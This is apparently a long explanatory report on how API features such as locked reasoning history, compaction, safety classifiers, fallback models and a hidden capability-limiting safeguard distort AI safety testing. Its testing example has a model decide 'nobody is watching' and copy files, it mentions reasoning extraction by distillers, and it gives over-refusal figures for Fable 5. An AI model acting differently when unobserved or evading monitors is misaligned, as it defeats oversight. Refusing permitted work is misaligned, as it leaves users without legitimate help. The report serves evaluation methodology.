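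The tester can run this in two ways. The first is to discard everything after the email and let the model do all ten steps again. This measures the full effect of the change, but the model may take a different path and never reach the files. The second is to keep the ten steps as they were and sample only the last decision. This isolates the decision, but the history may be inconsistent. For example, if the model wrote "nobody is watching" at step four, the new email contradicts it.

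A tester can find and fix such contradictions when the traces are readable, but can't tell from encrypted traces whether the model's input still includes its old conclusions about an email that no longer exists.

### Anthropic's preserved-thinking rule

In September 2026, Anthropic began to restrict the second kind of replay. When a customer sends back a thinking block, the API now checks that the system prompt, the tools and every earlier message are the same as when Claude produced the block. If anything has changed, every thinking block after the change fails the check. The rule took effect model by model, and for most models it depends on when the customer opened the account.

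| Model | Released in 2026 | Accounts created before 31 August | Accounts created since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September | Exempt | Covered |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | Exempt | Covered |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 28 September | Exempt | Covered |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 7 October | Exempt | Covered |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 | 9 November | Covered | Covered |

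Two laboratories can therefore run the same replay code on Opus 5.5 and get different results. The one that opened its account in July gets an answer, but the one that opened its account in September gets an error message that the block is "bound to a different conversation", usually with the name of the part that changed.

Customers can instead have the API drop the affected blocks by sending a special header and setting the prefix_mismatch_behavior field to "drop_block". The request then succeeds, the model answers without that reasoning, and the response lists the removed blocks. Customers can also delete the thinking blocks themselves before sending the request.

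Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a notice to customers, says that locking conversation history is meant to stop distillation, in this case by people who train rival models on Claude's reasoning without permission. Anthropic says these people altered earlier turns to get Claude to reveal reasoning that Anthropic had encrypted, often on an industrial scale with thousands of fake accounts. Anthropic locked history for new accounts first because it saw the most abuse there.

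This is a plausible reason, and the notice acknowledges that editing a conversation has legitimate uses. Most of the uses it discusses are software housekeeping, such as shortening old turns. It doesn't mention safety testing or offer testers an exemption.

Ordinary test harnesses can break the rule by accident. Many add a temporary reminder to the conversation, such as the number of steps left, and delete it before the next request. OpenRouter notes that on accounts subject to the rule, this deletion invalidates every thinking block after the reminder. Anthropic's turn-scoped system messages, the trial feature from September, serve the same purpose without an edit because the reminder stays in the history.

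### Replay tests that still work

The check covers only what came before each block, so a change doesn't affect earlier reasoning. This gives testers more options than the rule's name suggests. The table applies to Claude Fable 5.2, where every account is covered.

| Test | What happens to the reasoning |
|---|---|
| Sample many continuations from an unchanged point | The model keeps all of it |
| Change the newest message and continue | The model keeps all of it |
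| Add a message at the end that corrects an earlier fact | The model keeps all of it |
| Change an earlier message and rerun everything after it | The model keeps what came before the change and reasons afresh after it |
| Change an earlier message and keep the later ones | Error, or the model loses every block after the change |
| Change the system prompt or tools and keep the conversation | Error, or the model loses every block |
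| Continue a transcript from another laboratory's account | The API drops that laboratory's blocks without an error |
| Continue the conversation with Claude Opus 5.5 | The API drops Fable 5.2's blocks without an error |

In the email example, the tester can still edit the email and have the model repeat all ten steps, but can keep the original steps fixed only if the model loses its reasoning about them. Adding a correction at the end avoids this loss but tests something different, because the model's input then includes the fact that the logs were unchecked when it made its earlier choices.

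A tester who drops thinking blocks has to drop them from both the original and the edited conversation, most simply at the same point in each. Otherwise the two differ both in the email and in whether the model has access to its earlier reasoning, and either difference could explain a change in behaviour. Dropping the blocks from both makes the comparison fair, but it tests the model without its earlier reasoning, which isn't how most customers use Claude.

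The last two rows of the table are more likely to mislead people, because the request still succeeds. With Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 and the 5.5 versions of Sonnet and Haiku, a customer can reuse a reasoning block only from the original account or one linked to it. If one laboratory publishes a transcript and another continues it, the second laboratory's model receives the messages without the reasoning behind them. Anthropic restricts reuse to protect privacy, since a block can contain personal information that isn't visible in the file, and to stop distillers from moving transcripts to new accounts.

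A similar limit affects comparisons between models. According to Anthropic's technical page *Preserved thinking*, Fable 5.2 can read Opus 5.5's reasoning on Anthropic's own API, but Opus 5.5 can't read Fable 5.2's. A tester who switches between them halfway through a task therefore gives Fable 5.2 more to work with than Opus 5.5. If Opus 5.5 behaves differently after the switch, the lost reasoning may be the cause.

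### OpenAI removes reasoning without an error

OpenAI introduced a similar check with GPT-6.2. If a customer edits or inserts something before a piece of reasoning, the API removes that reasoning and still returns an answer. It lists the removal and the reason for it in the `input_transformations` field. Anthropic's error is the better default for testers, because a harness that ignores OpenAI's field will report results for a model that was missing some of its earlier reasoning.

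OpenAI's check allows one useful test that Anthropic's doesn't. OpenAI doesn't remove the later reasoning just because a tester deletes a whole item and leaves the others unedited. A tester could therefore delete the email and see whether the model still copies the files. The later reasoning may still mention the email, so if the model copies the files again, that wouldn't prove that the email was irrelevant.

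The check also covers an optional label that identifies the end user. If a harness gives each request a new label, GPT-6.2 loses its earlier reasoning every time, even though the conversation is unchanged.

GPT-5.6 models read their reasoning from earlier turns by default, while older OpenAI models read only the current turn's. If a tester finds that GPT-5.6 sticks to a bad plan for longer than GPT-5.5, this default may be the cause. Setting reasoning.context to "current_turn" would limit GPT-5.6 to the current turn's reasoning, as with GPT-5.5.

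### Conversations the provider stores or compresses

When testers resend the whole conversation with each request, their logs hold everything except what the provider added. With OpenAI's Responses API, they can instead send just the new message and the identifier of the previous response. On 2 November 2026, Anthropic launched a trial of a similar feature called message threads. A thread expires five minutes after its last request, and Anthropic deletes it within an hour of its last use. Testers who rely on either system need to save each turn themselves, or they won't be able to repeat the test the next day.

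Providers also shorten long conversations through compaction, replacing older material with something shorter so that the rest fits in the model's input. OpenAI returns the shortened material as an encrypted item that is "not intended to be human-interpretable". Customers can request compaction or set a conversation length at which it starts automatically. xAI's *Advanced API Usage* describes much the same arrangement for Grok 4.7, with an encrypted item that customers must return unmodified.

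This matters for failures that appear late in a long task. Suppose a tool result at the start warns an agent not to touch a certain folder, and the agent deletes the folder six hours later. The agent may have ignored the warning, or compaction may have removed it. A tester could check whether the warning was still there if the compaction summary were readable, but not if it is encrypted. According to OpenAI documentation quoted in *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, OpenAI's separate compaction service keeps the user's messages word for word and replaces the assistant's messages, tool calls and tool results. The service would therefore keep a warning from the user but might lose one in a tool result.

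The tester can still run the task with and without compaction, as long as the full conversation fits in the model's input. If the agent deletes the folder only in the runs with compaction, the summary is the likely cause. Asking the agent about the warning after compaction is easier, but the question may prompt it to recall a warning that had stopped affecting its behavior.

The way compaction starts can also change the result. Developers can add tools to an OpenAI conversation partway through. Automatic compaction preserves those tools, but compaction that the developer triggers within a request drops them, and the developer has to supply them again. A tester who triggers compaction to save time and forgets this step will see the model stop using a dangerous tool only because it no longer has it.

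## Safety filters and fallback models that announce themselves

When a safety classifier stops a request, the tester may get no answer, part of an answer, or a complete answer from a different model. Providers now report most of these events in the response, although Fable 5 originally had one safeguard that its responses didn't disclose. A tester who reads the right fields can see what happened, but still has to decide how to score a question that the requested model never answered.

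### A stop before the model writes anything

Suppose a tester asks Claude Fable 5 how a piece of malware spreads, and a classifier stops the request. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the API returns a normal response with a success code, not an error. The content is empty, the output token count is 0, and the stop_reason field is "refusal". The stop_details.category field gives the policy area, here "cyber".

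When Claude itself declines, it does so in an ordinary text answer, according to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*. A harness that searches stop_reason for "refusal" therefore counts the classifier's stops but none of the model's own refusals. Some testers may have code that assumes otherwise, because Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) wrote in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, at the model's launch, that both kinds return that stop_reason.

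Fable 5 launched with three categories, and Anthropic now lists five. The last column of the table shows which tests I think each category is likely to disrupt.

| Category | What the request could do | Tests at risk |
|---|---|---|
| cyber | Help with malware or exploits | Hacking benchmarks |
| bio | Help with dangerous laboratory methods | Biology exams and laboratory planning |
| frontier_llm | Help develop competing AI models | Tests of AI research ability |
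| reasoning_extraction | Get the model to reproduce its internal reasoning in its answer | Tests that ask for reasoning in a scratchpad |
| general_harms | Break another part of the usage policy | General benchmarks of harmful requests |

Safety testers can't read Claude's raw reasoning, so an obvious substitute is to ask the model to think in a marked section of its answer. Anthropic lists this kind of scratchpad as a common trigger for the reasoning category, even when the instruction is in a system prompt or tool description. A classifier could therefore stop a harmless test because of its format. Anthropic recommends no fallback model for this category and advises customers to change the prompt.

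Anthropic's billing gives a rough idea of which stops are most likely to be mistakes. Anthropic charges for requests stopped before any output if the stop falls in the bio, frontier_llm or reasoning_extraction category, because it measured few false positives there as of September 2026. It doesn't charge for such stops in the other two categories, which suggests that it is less sure those stops are correct.

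### A stop partway through a task

Classifiers also check the reply while the model is writing it. A tester who streams the reply, receiving it piece by piece, may get a sentence or two and then the "refusal" stop reason. Anthropic tells customers to discard the partial text, but a safety tester has good reason to save it, because it may show that the model had started to comply. An opening sentence doesn't prove that the rest would have been harmful, though.

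With AI agents, the stop can come much later. LatchBio, a biology software company, did 10,552 benchmark runs with Fable 5.1 on the day the model came out. LatchBio's *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong* reports that most stops on its biosecurity benchmarks came almost at once. On its other benchmarks, most came after the model had begun its analysis. In the median such case, the model had written about 1,900 tokens and run four shell commands. In 40% of these cases, it had opened an .h5ad data file, so the file's contents may have triggered the classifier.

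This puts long tasks at a disadvantage. If each step has a 2% chance of triggering a classifier, a 50-step task has a 1 − 0.98⁵⁰ = 64% chance of being stopped. LatchBio's long tasks all ended in a refusal. Anthropic also warns that after a stop, the API will keep refusing until the customer removes or rewords the turn that caused it.

Testers can also send requests in batches, which run in the background. Anthropic labels a stopped request in a batch "succeeded", so a script that checks only for errors will count it as having worked.

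### When another model takes over

A customer can have a second model answer after a stop. If the customer sets the fallbacks field to "default", Anthropic chooses the model for each category. Customers can instead choose up to three models themselves. The fallback runs only when a classifier caused the stop, so a customer still gets an error if the requested model is overloaded.

A fallback leaves three signs in the response. The `model` field names the model that answered. A fallback block in the content marks where one model's text ends and the other's begins, and gives the category that caused the switch. `usage.iterations` lists every attempt with its token counts.

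| What happened | Model field | Fallback block | usage.iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The requested model answered | Requested model | None | No fallback_message entry |
| A classifier stopped the requested model and another one answered | Fallback model | Present | A message entry for the requested model and a fallback_message entry for the other |
| The API sent the turn straight to the fallback model | Fallback model | None | A fallback_message entry only |

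If classifiers stop every model on the list, the last attempt still appears as a fallback_message entry. A script that looks for answers by fallback models therefore also has to check stop_reason.

Sticky routing sends that turn straight to the fallback model. Once a conversation has fallen back, the API records which model answered and sends later turns directly to it if the request includes the fallbacks field. Anthropic does this to avoid paying for an attempt that a classifier would probably stop again. The record lasts about an hour and covers the customer's whole organisation. Anthropic calls the routing "best-effort", so the requested model may return at any time.

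Suppose a question about viruses triggers a fallback on turn 3 of a 20-turn test conversation. The fallback model may then write the last 17 answers too, even if they are about cooking. A harness that counts fallback blocks would record one, even though the fallback model wrote 18 of the 20 answers. Bricken and colleagues recommend usage.iterations as the reliable check.

Streaming the reply can also change the answer. Without streaming, the API drops the first model's partial text and the fallback model starts afresh. If the tester streams the reply, the fallback model receives that text and continues from it, so the text amounts to a prefill written by another model. If the combined answer is harmful, the tester has to check the position of the fallback block to see which model wrote the harmful part.

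If the fallback model has reached its rate limit, the API returns the stop instead of an answer. A tester who sends 500 requests at once might therefore record more stops than one who sends the same requests slowly.

### Errors and suspensions at OpenAI

OpenAI's API reports some safety stops as errors. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes one such error, cyber_policy, for models that OpenAI rates High or Critical for hacking ability. For most customers, the error means that suspicious activity has crossed a threshold and OpenAI has temporarily withdrawn access to the model. For organisations whose data OpenAI has agreed not to retain, it can also mean that a classifier flagged the individual request, and the error may arrive partway through a streamed reply.

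A cyber_policy error can come from a request that has nothing to do with hacking. Once a tester's account loses access, even a spelling question will return the same error, and a harness that groups errors by question would wrongly list spelling among the subjects OpenAI blocks.

The suspension can affect people who have nothing to do with the test. If an organisation doesn't label its users, OpenAI may suspend the whole organisation. If it sends a stable safety_identifier for each person, OpenAI may suspend only the person running the test, after human review and warnings. A university could use these labels to keep one group's hacking tests from getting everyone else suspended.

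OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes a similar process for GPT-5. An organisation that repeatedly sends high-risk requests gets errors and a warning email, and it loses access to the model if the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days. OpenAI can also block a single identifier, and says it can't currently unblock one.

OpenAI has also let earlier requests affect how it handles later ones on other subjects. In June 2026, OpenAI told customers on its help page *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* that if an account sent many risky biology or hacking requests, every request it sent to GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra could face extra checks. New flagged requests could extend the extra checks. By the end of July, the page no longer included this passage, so OpenAI may have changed the rule or only stopped describing it.

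*Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, an April blog post (Vaughan, 2026), reports that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, sent flagged requests to GPT-5.2, a model with weaker hacking skills. This rule had a larger effect on test results, and after repeated flags, Codex could send all of the account's requests to GPT-5.2. Codex displayed a notice, and the model field in the logs showed the model that actually answered.

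### Filter reports from Google and Microsoft

Google's newer API for its Gemini models returns an error when a filter blocks a request or a reply. Google's *Safety settings* lists four error codes. Three of them, "jailbreak", "prohibited_content" and "blocklist", mean that a filter blocked the request. The fourth, "safety", can mean that a filter blocked either the request or the reply, so a tester who gets this code can't tell whether Gemini wrote something harmful or never received the question.

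Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* describes a response format that distinguishes blocked requests, which have a blockReason, from blocked replies, which have the finishReason "SAFETY". The response can also include scores for how likely and how severe the harm is in each category. In one sample, the filter gave a reply a probability of 0.95 for dangerous content and removed the text. A tester couldn't read that reply but could still count it as something the model wrote.

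Google's adjustable filters are off by default on Gemini 2.5 and later models, and they return no scores when off. Another setting returns scores without blocking anything, but only some customers can use it. Google says it doesn't update the adjustable filters for a model version after release, which makes tests easier to repeat.

Microsoft gives testers more detail on Azure, its cloud service, which hosts OpenAI's models. Microsoft's *Guardrail annotations (classic)* describes ratings of safe, low, medium or high for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, with a separate field for whether the filter blocked the text. Azure rates both the request and the reply, and customers can receive the ratings even for filters they have set not to block. *Azure OpenAI content filtering* says that when a filter blocks something, the customer gets either an error or the finish reason "content_filter".

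### How a test harness scores a stop

Inspect, a widely used test harness that UK AISI maintains, converts Claude's "refusal" stop reason to "content_filter" and, by default, treats the stop like any other output. The scorer then typically gives the run zero, which UK AISI's *Fallbacks* calls "indistinguishable from a genuine failure of the task". On a safety benchmark that counts harmful replies, the same stop would probably look like good behaviour.

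Testers can turn on an option called fail_on_refusal, which records the stop as an error and gives its category. On its own, this option halts the whole evaluation at the first stop, so most testers will want to combine it with the option that keeps the evaluation going. But a run that ends in an error normally has no score, so the average leaves out the stopped questions instead of counting them as failures.

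Retries can also affect the results. One of Inspect's two built-in agents retries a stopped request three times by default, and the other doesn't retry. If a classifier stops half of the model's varied replies to a question, a single attempt has a 50% chance of being stopped, but the chance that all four attempts are stopped is only about 6%. The same model would therefore appear more permissive when tested with the agent that retries.

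Classifiers can also stop the grading model. That model has to read the replies it scores, and the most dangerous replies are the most likely to trigger a filter, so a safety test could lose its worst results at this stage. Inspect also applies fail_on_refusal to graders unless the tester sets it separately.

When a fallback model answers, Inspect records both models' names and counts the fallbacks in each run, so testers can keep only the runs that the requested model completed alone. Inspect also logs turns that sticky routing sent to the fallback model. According to UK AISI's page, the API doesn't report why the first model's classifier stopped the request, but Anthropic's current format includes the category in the fallback block.

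### Scoring 300 stops out of 1,000

In a hypothetical safety test, a classifier stops 300 of 1,000 harmful requests, and 35 of the model's replies to the other 700 are unsafe. In a hypothetical capability test, a classifier stops 300 of 1,000 tasks, and the model solves 420 of the other 700. The table shows the results of both tests under each way of handling the stops.

| Treatment of the stops | Unsafe replies | Tasks solved |
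|---|---|---|
| Count them as safe, or as failed tasks | 35 / 1,000 = 3.5% | 420 / 1,000 = 42% |
| Drop them | 35 / 700 = 5% | 420 / 700 = 60% |
| Allow for any answer the model might have given | 3.5% to 33.5% | 42% to 72% |

The ranges come from imagining the extremes. If the model would have answered all 300 stopped requests safely, its own unsafe rate is 35 / 1,000. If it would have answered all of them unsafely, the rate is 335 / 1,000. In general, if a tester sends N requests, a classifier stops s of them and the tester observes k events, the model's own rate lies between

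k / N and (k + s) / N.

The width of this range is s / N, the share of requests the classifier stopped. Sending ten times as many requests would reduce the random error at each end, but the range would still be about 30 points wide.

Excluding stopped requests gives the right answer only if the model would have done as well on them as on the rest. There is little reason to expect that, because classifiers select requests by subject. In LatchBio's tests, Fable 5.1 almost always declined work on pathogens but never declined questions about model organisms such as zebrafish and mice.

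The true unsafe rate could well be near the bottom of the range if the model would have refused most of the stopped requests anyway. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of a set of advanced hacking requests with the filters on, and 2.0% with them off for approved customers. The model's own training accounted for nearly all of the refusals on those requests. But nobody could have known this from the filtered results alone, and another model might behave differently.

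Suppose a fallback model answers the 300 stopped tasks and solves 120. The combined score is (420 + 120) / 1,000 = 54%. If a leaderboard lists this score under the requested model's name, that model gets credit for 120 tasks it never attempted. Its own score could be lower than 54% or as high as 72%.

A change to the classifier can look like a change in the model. Suppose the provider loosens the filter so it stops only 100 of the 1,000 harmful requests, and the 200 newly answered requests produce 35 unsafe replies. A tester who counts stopped requests as safe would see the unsafe rate rise from 3.5% to 7%, even if the model's weights were identical.

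### What happened to Fable 5's scores

When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, testers had to decide how to handle its refusals. Vals AI, a benchmarking company, met so many that it used Claude Opus 4.8 as a fallback (*Claude Fable 5*, 2026). It also published scores that counted each refusal as a failure. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a set of expert-level science questions, with the fallback and 55.56% with refusals counted as failures. Those scores ranked it second and 94th, respectively.

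The difference between the two scores shows that Opus 4.8 supplied correct answers to 37.6% of the questions. Fable 5's own accuracy on the full set could have been as low as 55.56% or higher than 93.18%. It was probably much closer to the higher figure, since a weaker model did well on the questions Fable 5 didn't answer, but this is a guess.

Averages over many subjects hide this problem. Counting refusals as failures lowered Fable 5's overall score on the Vals Index only from 75.14% to 74.92%. Artificial Analysis (2026), another benchmarking company, included the fallback answers in its score and reported that Opus 4.8 had answered about 8% of tasks, mostly science questions.

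Dropping a few tasks can change which model ranks higher when two are close. Tessl, which sells software for coding agents, compared Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 on 917 tasks and found average scores of 92.9 and 92.0. It had excluded another 26 tasks that Opus 4.8 finished and Fable 5 refused. If those count as zeros, Fable 5's average falls to 90.3. Opus 4.8 would then lead by 1.7 points, assuming it did as well on those 26 tasks as on the rest.

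Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, used a better method. It compared models on the tasks that Fable 5 had completed without the fallback model, and also on the full set with the fallback's work included. On the first group, Fable 5 passed 22.8%, GPT-5.5 passed 23.8% and Opus 4.8 passed 15.8%. GPT-5.5 passed 24.0% of the full set, so the tasks that Fable 5's classifiers diverted don't seem to have been much harder or easier than the others, at least for GPT-5.5.

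The other published figures for this test are harder to reconcile. The pass rate was 17.6% on diverted tasks and 22.0% overall, which would mean that about 15% of tasks were diverted, but the article reports that Fable 5 refused about 35%. The two percentages may count different things, and readers would need the number of tasks in each group to tell.

Anthropic has since changed the classifiers without changing the model's name. When it re-released Fable 5 after a temporary withdrawal, the model scored 54.8% on the APEX-SWE software test, roughly 10 points below its June result. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* attributes the drop mainly to a new cybersecurity classifier that sent more harmless coding requests to Opus 4.8. In August, Anthropic retrained the biology classifier, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its own tests. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology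 safeguards* (2026) also lists Opus 5 as the fallback model, so combined scores from June and August reflect different fallback rates and different fallback models.

The choice of agent software also had a large effect. On one of LatchBio's biology benchmarks, Fable 5.1 refused 49.3% of the time with software called Pi and 16.8% with Claude Code. Opus 5 refused more often with Claude Code than with Pi on all the benchmarks outside biosecurity. The same questions can evidently trigger a classifier more or less often depending on the text the software puts around them.

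### Why earlier requests affect later ones

The usual formulas for error bars assume that samples are independent, meaning one result doesn't change the chances of the next. Account history breaks this assumption because a provider may treat request 500 differently depending on the 499 before it.

For example, searching for a one-in-10,000 behaviour takes about 30,000 samples, and sending that many similar requests about hacking is likely to cross a provider's threshold. If the provider suspends the account after 2,000 requests, the tester has only an 18% chance of having seen the behaviour.

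Sticky routing could spoil a smaller test. Anthropic identifies a conversation by a hash, a short code computed from its content, so repeated samples from the same starting point may count as one conversation. Suppose a classifier stops 5% of replies at random and a tester takes 100 samples one after another with fallbacks on. The requested model would write about 95 of the answers if each sample were routed independently, but only about 19 on average if the first stop sends every later sample to the fallback model. Testers can avoid this by leaving out the fallbacks field.

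Stops also cluster within conversations. A tester who has 50 conversations of 20 turns and finds that a classifier stopped 30% of the turns might report a standard error of 1.4 points, as for 1,000 independent samples. If the correlation between turns in the same conversation is ρ and each conversation has m turns, the effective number of samples is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

With n = 1,000, m = 20 and ρ = 0.5, the effective sample size is about 95, and the standard error rises to 4.7 points. The tester can avoid the worst of this by treating each conversation as one observation.

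A suspension or an account-wide check is harder to correct for, because it affects every request on the account. Running the questions in random order at least keeps the effect from falling on a single subject. Testers can also send the same 50 harmless questions at the start and end of a run. If the later answers are slower, come from another model or fail more often, the provider may have started treating the account differently during the run.

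### What the filtered results are good for

Providers can reply that the filtered system is the right thing to test because it is what customers use, and for many purposes they are right. Someone deciding whether to put Fable 5 in a hospital's software needs to know how often it will answer, and doesn't need the score of an unfiltered version they can't buy. If a classifier reliably stops requests for help with a weapon, the public is safer whether or not the model would have refused them.

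| Question | How to treat the stops |
|---|---|
| How often will a customer get an unsafe reply? | Count them as safe |
| How much work will a customer get done without a fallback? | Count them as failures |
| How much will the customer get done with a fallback? | Use the combined score and name both models |
| How would the model behave without the classifier? | Report the range |
| Has the new model become more cautious than the old one? | Compare the ranges, or use only requests that reached both models |

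Fallback rates in tests can differ from those customers see. Anthropic said that Fable 5 fell back in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, while Artificial Analysis recorded fallbacks in about 8% of its tasks and Vals AI saw them on almost every biology and hacking question. A benchmark full of science questions exaggerates how often an ordinary customer would trigger the filter. A tester's account may also have triggered so many flags that the provider treats it more strictly than a customer's.

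The model's own behaviour matters whenever the filter is absent or fails. OpenAI already removes its system-level hacking filters for approved customers, and Anthropic loosened its biology classifier two months after launch. Users who relied on the classifier to stop a request would then depend on the model's learned behaviour.

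## Changes the API does not report, and how testers detect them

A provider can also change a model's answers without any sign of it in the API response. Claude Fable 5 launched with a safeguard that did this. Companies sometimes update models without saying so, and some hosts run a cheaper model than the one the customer asked for. Testers can detect some of these changes, but only by comparing many replies with replies from an unaltered copy of the model.

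### Claude Fable 5's hidden safeguard

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it announced classifiers for three areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. Claude Opus 4.8 would answer the requests they caught, and Anthropic promised to tell users each time this happened. Anthropic described a fourth safeguard only in the model's 319-page system card.

*Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026), an essay from the following day, reproduces the passage. The safeguard covered requests about developing frontier language models, such as building the systems that train them or designing AI chips. Anthropic wrote that it would "not be visible to the user" and that no other model would answer in Fable 5's place. Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would make it less effective at this work, and the card gave three examples of how.

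| Method | What it changes | What the API response might reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt modification | The text the model reads | A higher input token count, if the provider counts the added text |
| Steering vectors | The model's internal activity, by adding a fixed pattern of numbers as it runs | Nothing |
| Parameter-efficient fine-tuning | A small set of extra trained weights, which the provider can switch on for some requests | Nothing |

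The last column is an inference from how the methods work. With all three, the model field could still correctly name Fable 5.

Anthropic said it was worried about speeding up other developers who might lack comparable safeguards. It expected the intervention to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Anthropic rewrote the passage two days after launch, so the current version of its *System Card* (2026) no longer contains these estimates.

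The share of a particular tester's requests that were affected could have been very different from the average of one in 3,300. If all the affected requests came from 0.1% of organisations, and those organisations sent average amounts of traffic, Anthropic would have weakened 30% of their requests. Those organisations might well have included a laboratory testing whether Fable 5 could do AI research.

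Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who evaluates AI agents, objected that his team could no longer tell whether the model had failed or Anthropic had intervened. Suppose Fable 5 solves 20 of 50 tasks on training infrastructure. It may be bad at these tasks, or it may be able to solve 35 of them without Anthropic's intervention. The tester would get the same kind of response in both cases.

Early prototypes of Anthropic's safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures, and the affected copies of the model appeared distressed. Anthropic therefore tracked signs of distress, and the version it launched didn't increase them. An outside tester who had used a prototype would probably have mistaken the safeguard's effects for a fault in the model.

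The essay describes asking friends in AI safety research whether their own projects would trigger the safeguard, and almost none could tell. Research on how a model works internally, or on making its training safer, can look a lot like frontier development.

### Why Anthropic hid it, and why it stopped

Anthropic reversed the decision the day after the launch. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the company apologised and said it had "made the wrong tradeoff". Anthropic would now visibly route flagged requests to Opus 4.8 or return a refusal reason through the API, as with the other classifiers.

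*After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes the original safeguard as a switch to a less capable model, which the system card had ruled out. The distinction matters to testers because the model field could have revealed a switch, but it would still list a weakened Fable 5 as Fable 5.

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation for hiding the safeguard. Anthropic said that a visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it, and that this takes time to get right. A hidden one could cover a narrower set of requests, which let Anthropic release the model quickly with few false positives.

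This argument has some merit. People trying to get around a classifier learn from each blocked attempt, and they learn much less if the only sign of a block is a slightly worse answer. But the essay points out that the same reasoning would apply to hacking and biology, where misuse seems more dangerous, and Anthropic made its safeguards in those areas visible from the start.

Users complain when a classifier wrongly blocks them, and companies use those complaints to improve it. Users can't report a hidden safeguard's false positives because they don't know about them, and a provider could gradually widen the safeguard without outsiders noticing. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, asked in *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* why Anthropic hadn't used a classifier that downgraded these requests. Anthropic did so soon afterwards. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of the system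 card, accepts that Anthropic had legitimate reasons to restrict this work but calls the hidden version a serious mistake.

The visible version has a drawback too. Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. One commenter on the essay was switched to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. The work was good enough that the commenter wouldn't have noticed the switch without the notification.

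For testing, a visible safeguard that catches too much is better than a hidden one that catches less, because testers can count the visible stops and work out how much they might have changed the score. If the safeguard is hidden, testers don't know which results to doubt.

### When GPT-5.3-Codex requests went to GPT-5.2

Four months earlier, OpenAI had sent some users' requests to an older model. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI rated High for hacking ability, and OpenAI launched it on 5 February 2026 with new monitoring. Over the following months, OpenAI changed what it told users about the consequences.

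| Date in 2026 | What users could learn | Where |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February | Monitors might affect people doing cybersecurity work | OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) |
| 5 February | OpenAI would route some high-risk traffic to less capable models | The system card |
| 12 February | GPT-5.2 had answered a request meant for GPT-5.3-Codex | A user's own log |
| Undated, after launch | OpenAI planned to add notices about rerouting | A message relayed on OpenAI's forum |
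| By 30 April | Codex displayed a notice when it rerouted a request | Vaughan's blog post |
| Undated, GPT-5.6 period | Codex would "not silently switch models" through its newer safety check | OpenAI's help page |

The user's log appears in *Ask HN* (2026), a question on the programmers' forum Hacker News. The user had been working with GPT-5.3-Codex since the morning, but in the afternoon it became much slower and felt different. After turning on detailed logging, the user found "gpt-5.2-2025-12-11" in the response's model field. The problem later returned even though the user had verified their identity with OpenAI, which was supposed to restore access.

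OpenAI had therefore disclosed model substitution on the first day, but only in the system card, and it hadn't yet built notices to tell users when it happened to them. The forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* quotes what appears to be OpenAI's plan to add these notices. It also quotes a different rule for the API, where OpenAI would return an error instead of substituting a model.

This was less serious for testers than Fable 5's safeguard, because a test harness that saved the model field would have caught the substitution.

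The monitor also wrongly flagged many difficult cases. In OpenAI's test of the second-stage monitor, only 37.1% of the user prompts and 24.1% of the model replies it flagged were high-risk or harmful. OpenAI had filled this test with borderline cases and earlier failures, so the figures don't apply to ordinary traffic, and not every flag led to rerouting. Still, a computer security benchmark is likely to contain borderline cases too.

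Testers couldn't have relied on a drop in scores to reveal the switch, because moving to an older model can evidently raise a score, lower it or leave it unchanged. On the 11 simulated networks for which OpenAI reports both models' results, GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded on 10 and GPT-5.2's reasoning version on 7. But when the security company Irregular tested both models, GPT-5.2 scored 100% on simulated network attacks and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 86%, while both scored 53% on avoiding detection. The software around the models may have differed in Irregular's comparison.

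### Updates and faults that nobody announces

A dated model name such as gpt-5.2-2025-12-11 normally identifies a fixed set of weights. The chat template, classifiers, sampling software and hardware can still change under the same name, and any of these changes can alter the model as served.

Some of these changes are accidents. In *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), Anthropic described three overlapping faults that made Claude's answers worse in August and September of that year. One sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a different maximum input length. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. Anthropic said its own evaluations hadn't captured the problems users were reporting.

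A tester who ran a benchmark during that hour would have found no field in the API response reporting the fault, because Anthropic didn't yet know what was wrong. Anthropic's routing also tended to keep sending a user to the same group of servers, so one laboratory could have found the model normal while another found it badly degraded.

Companies also change the software around a model on purpose. Goldman mentions complaints from earlier in 2026 that Anthropic had quietly changed Claude Code in ways that made it perform worse. Someone testing a model through Claude Code could mistake such a change for a change in the model's weights.

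### Hosts and resellers that serve something else

An open model's developer publishes the weights, but most customers pay another company to run them. That company can save money by compressing the weights, usually through quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits. A model with 70 billion parameters needs about 140 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits per parameter and about 35 at 4 bits. The smaller version runs on fewer chips, but rounding the weights changes some of the model's answers.

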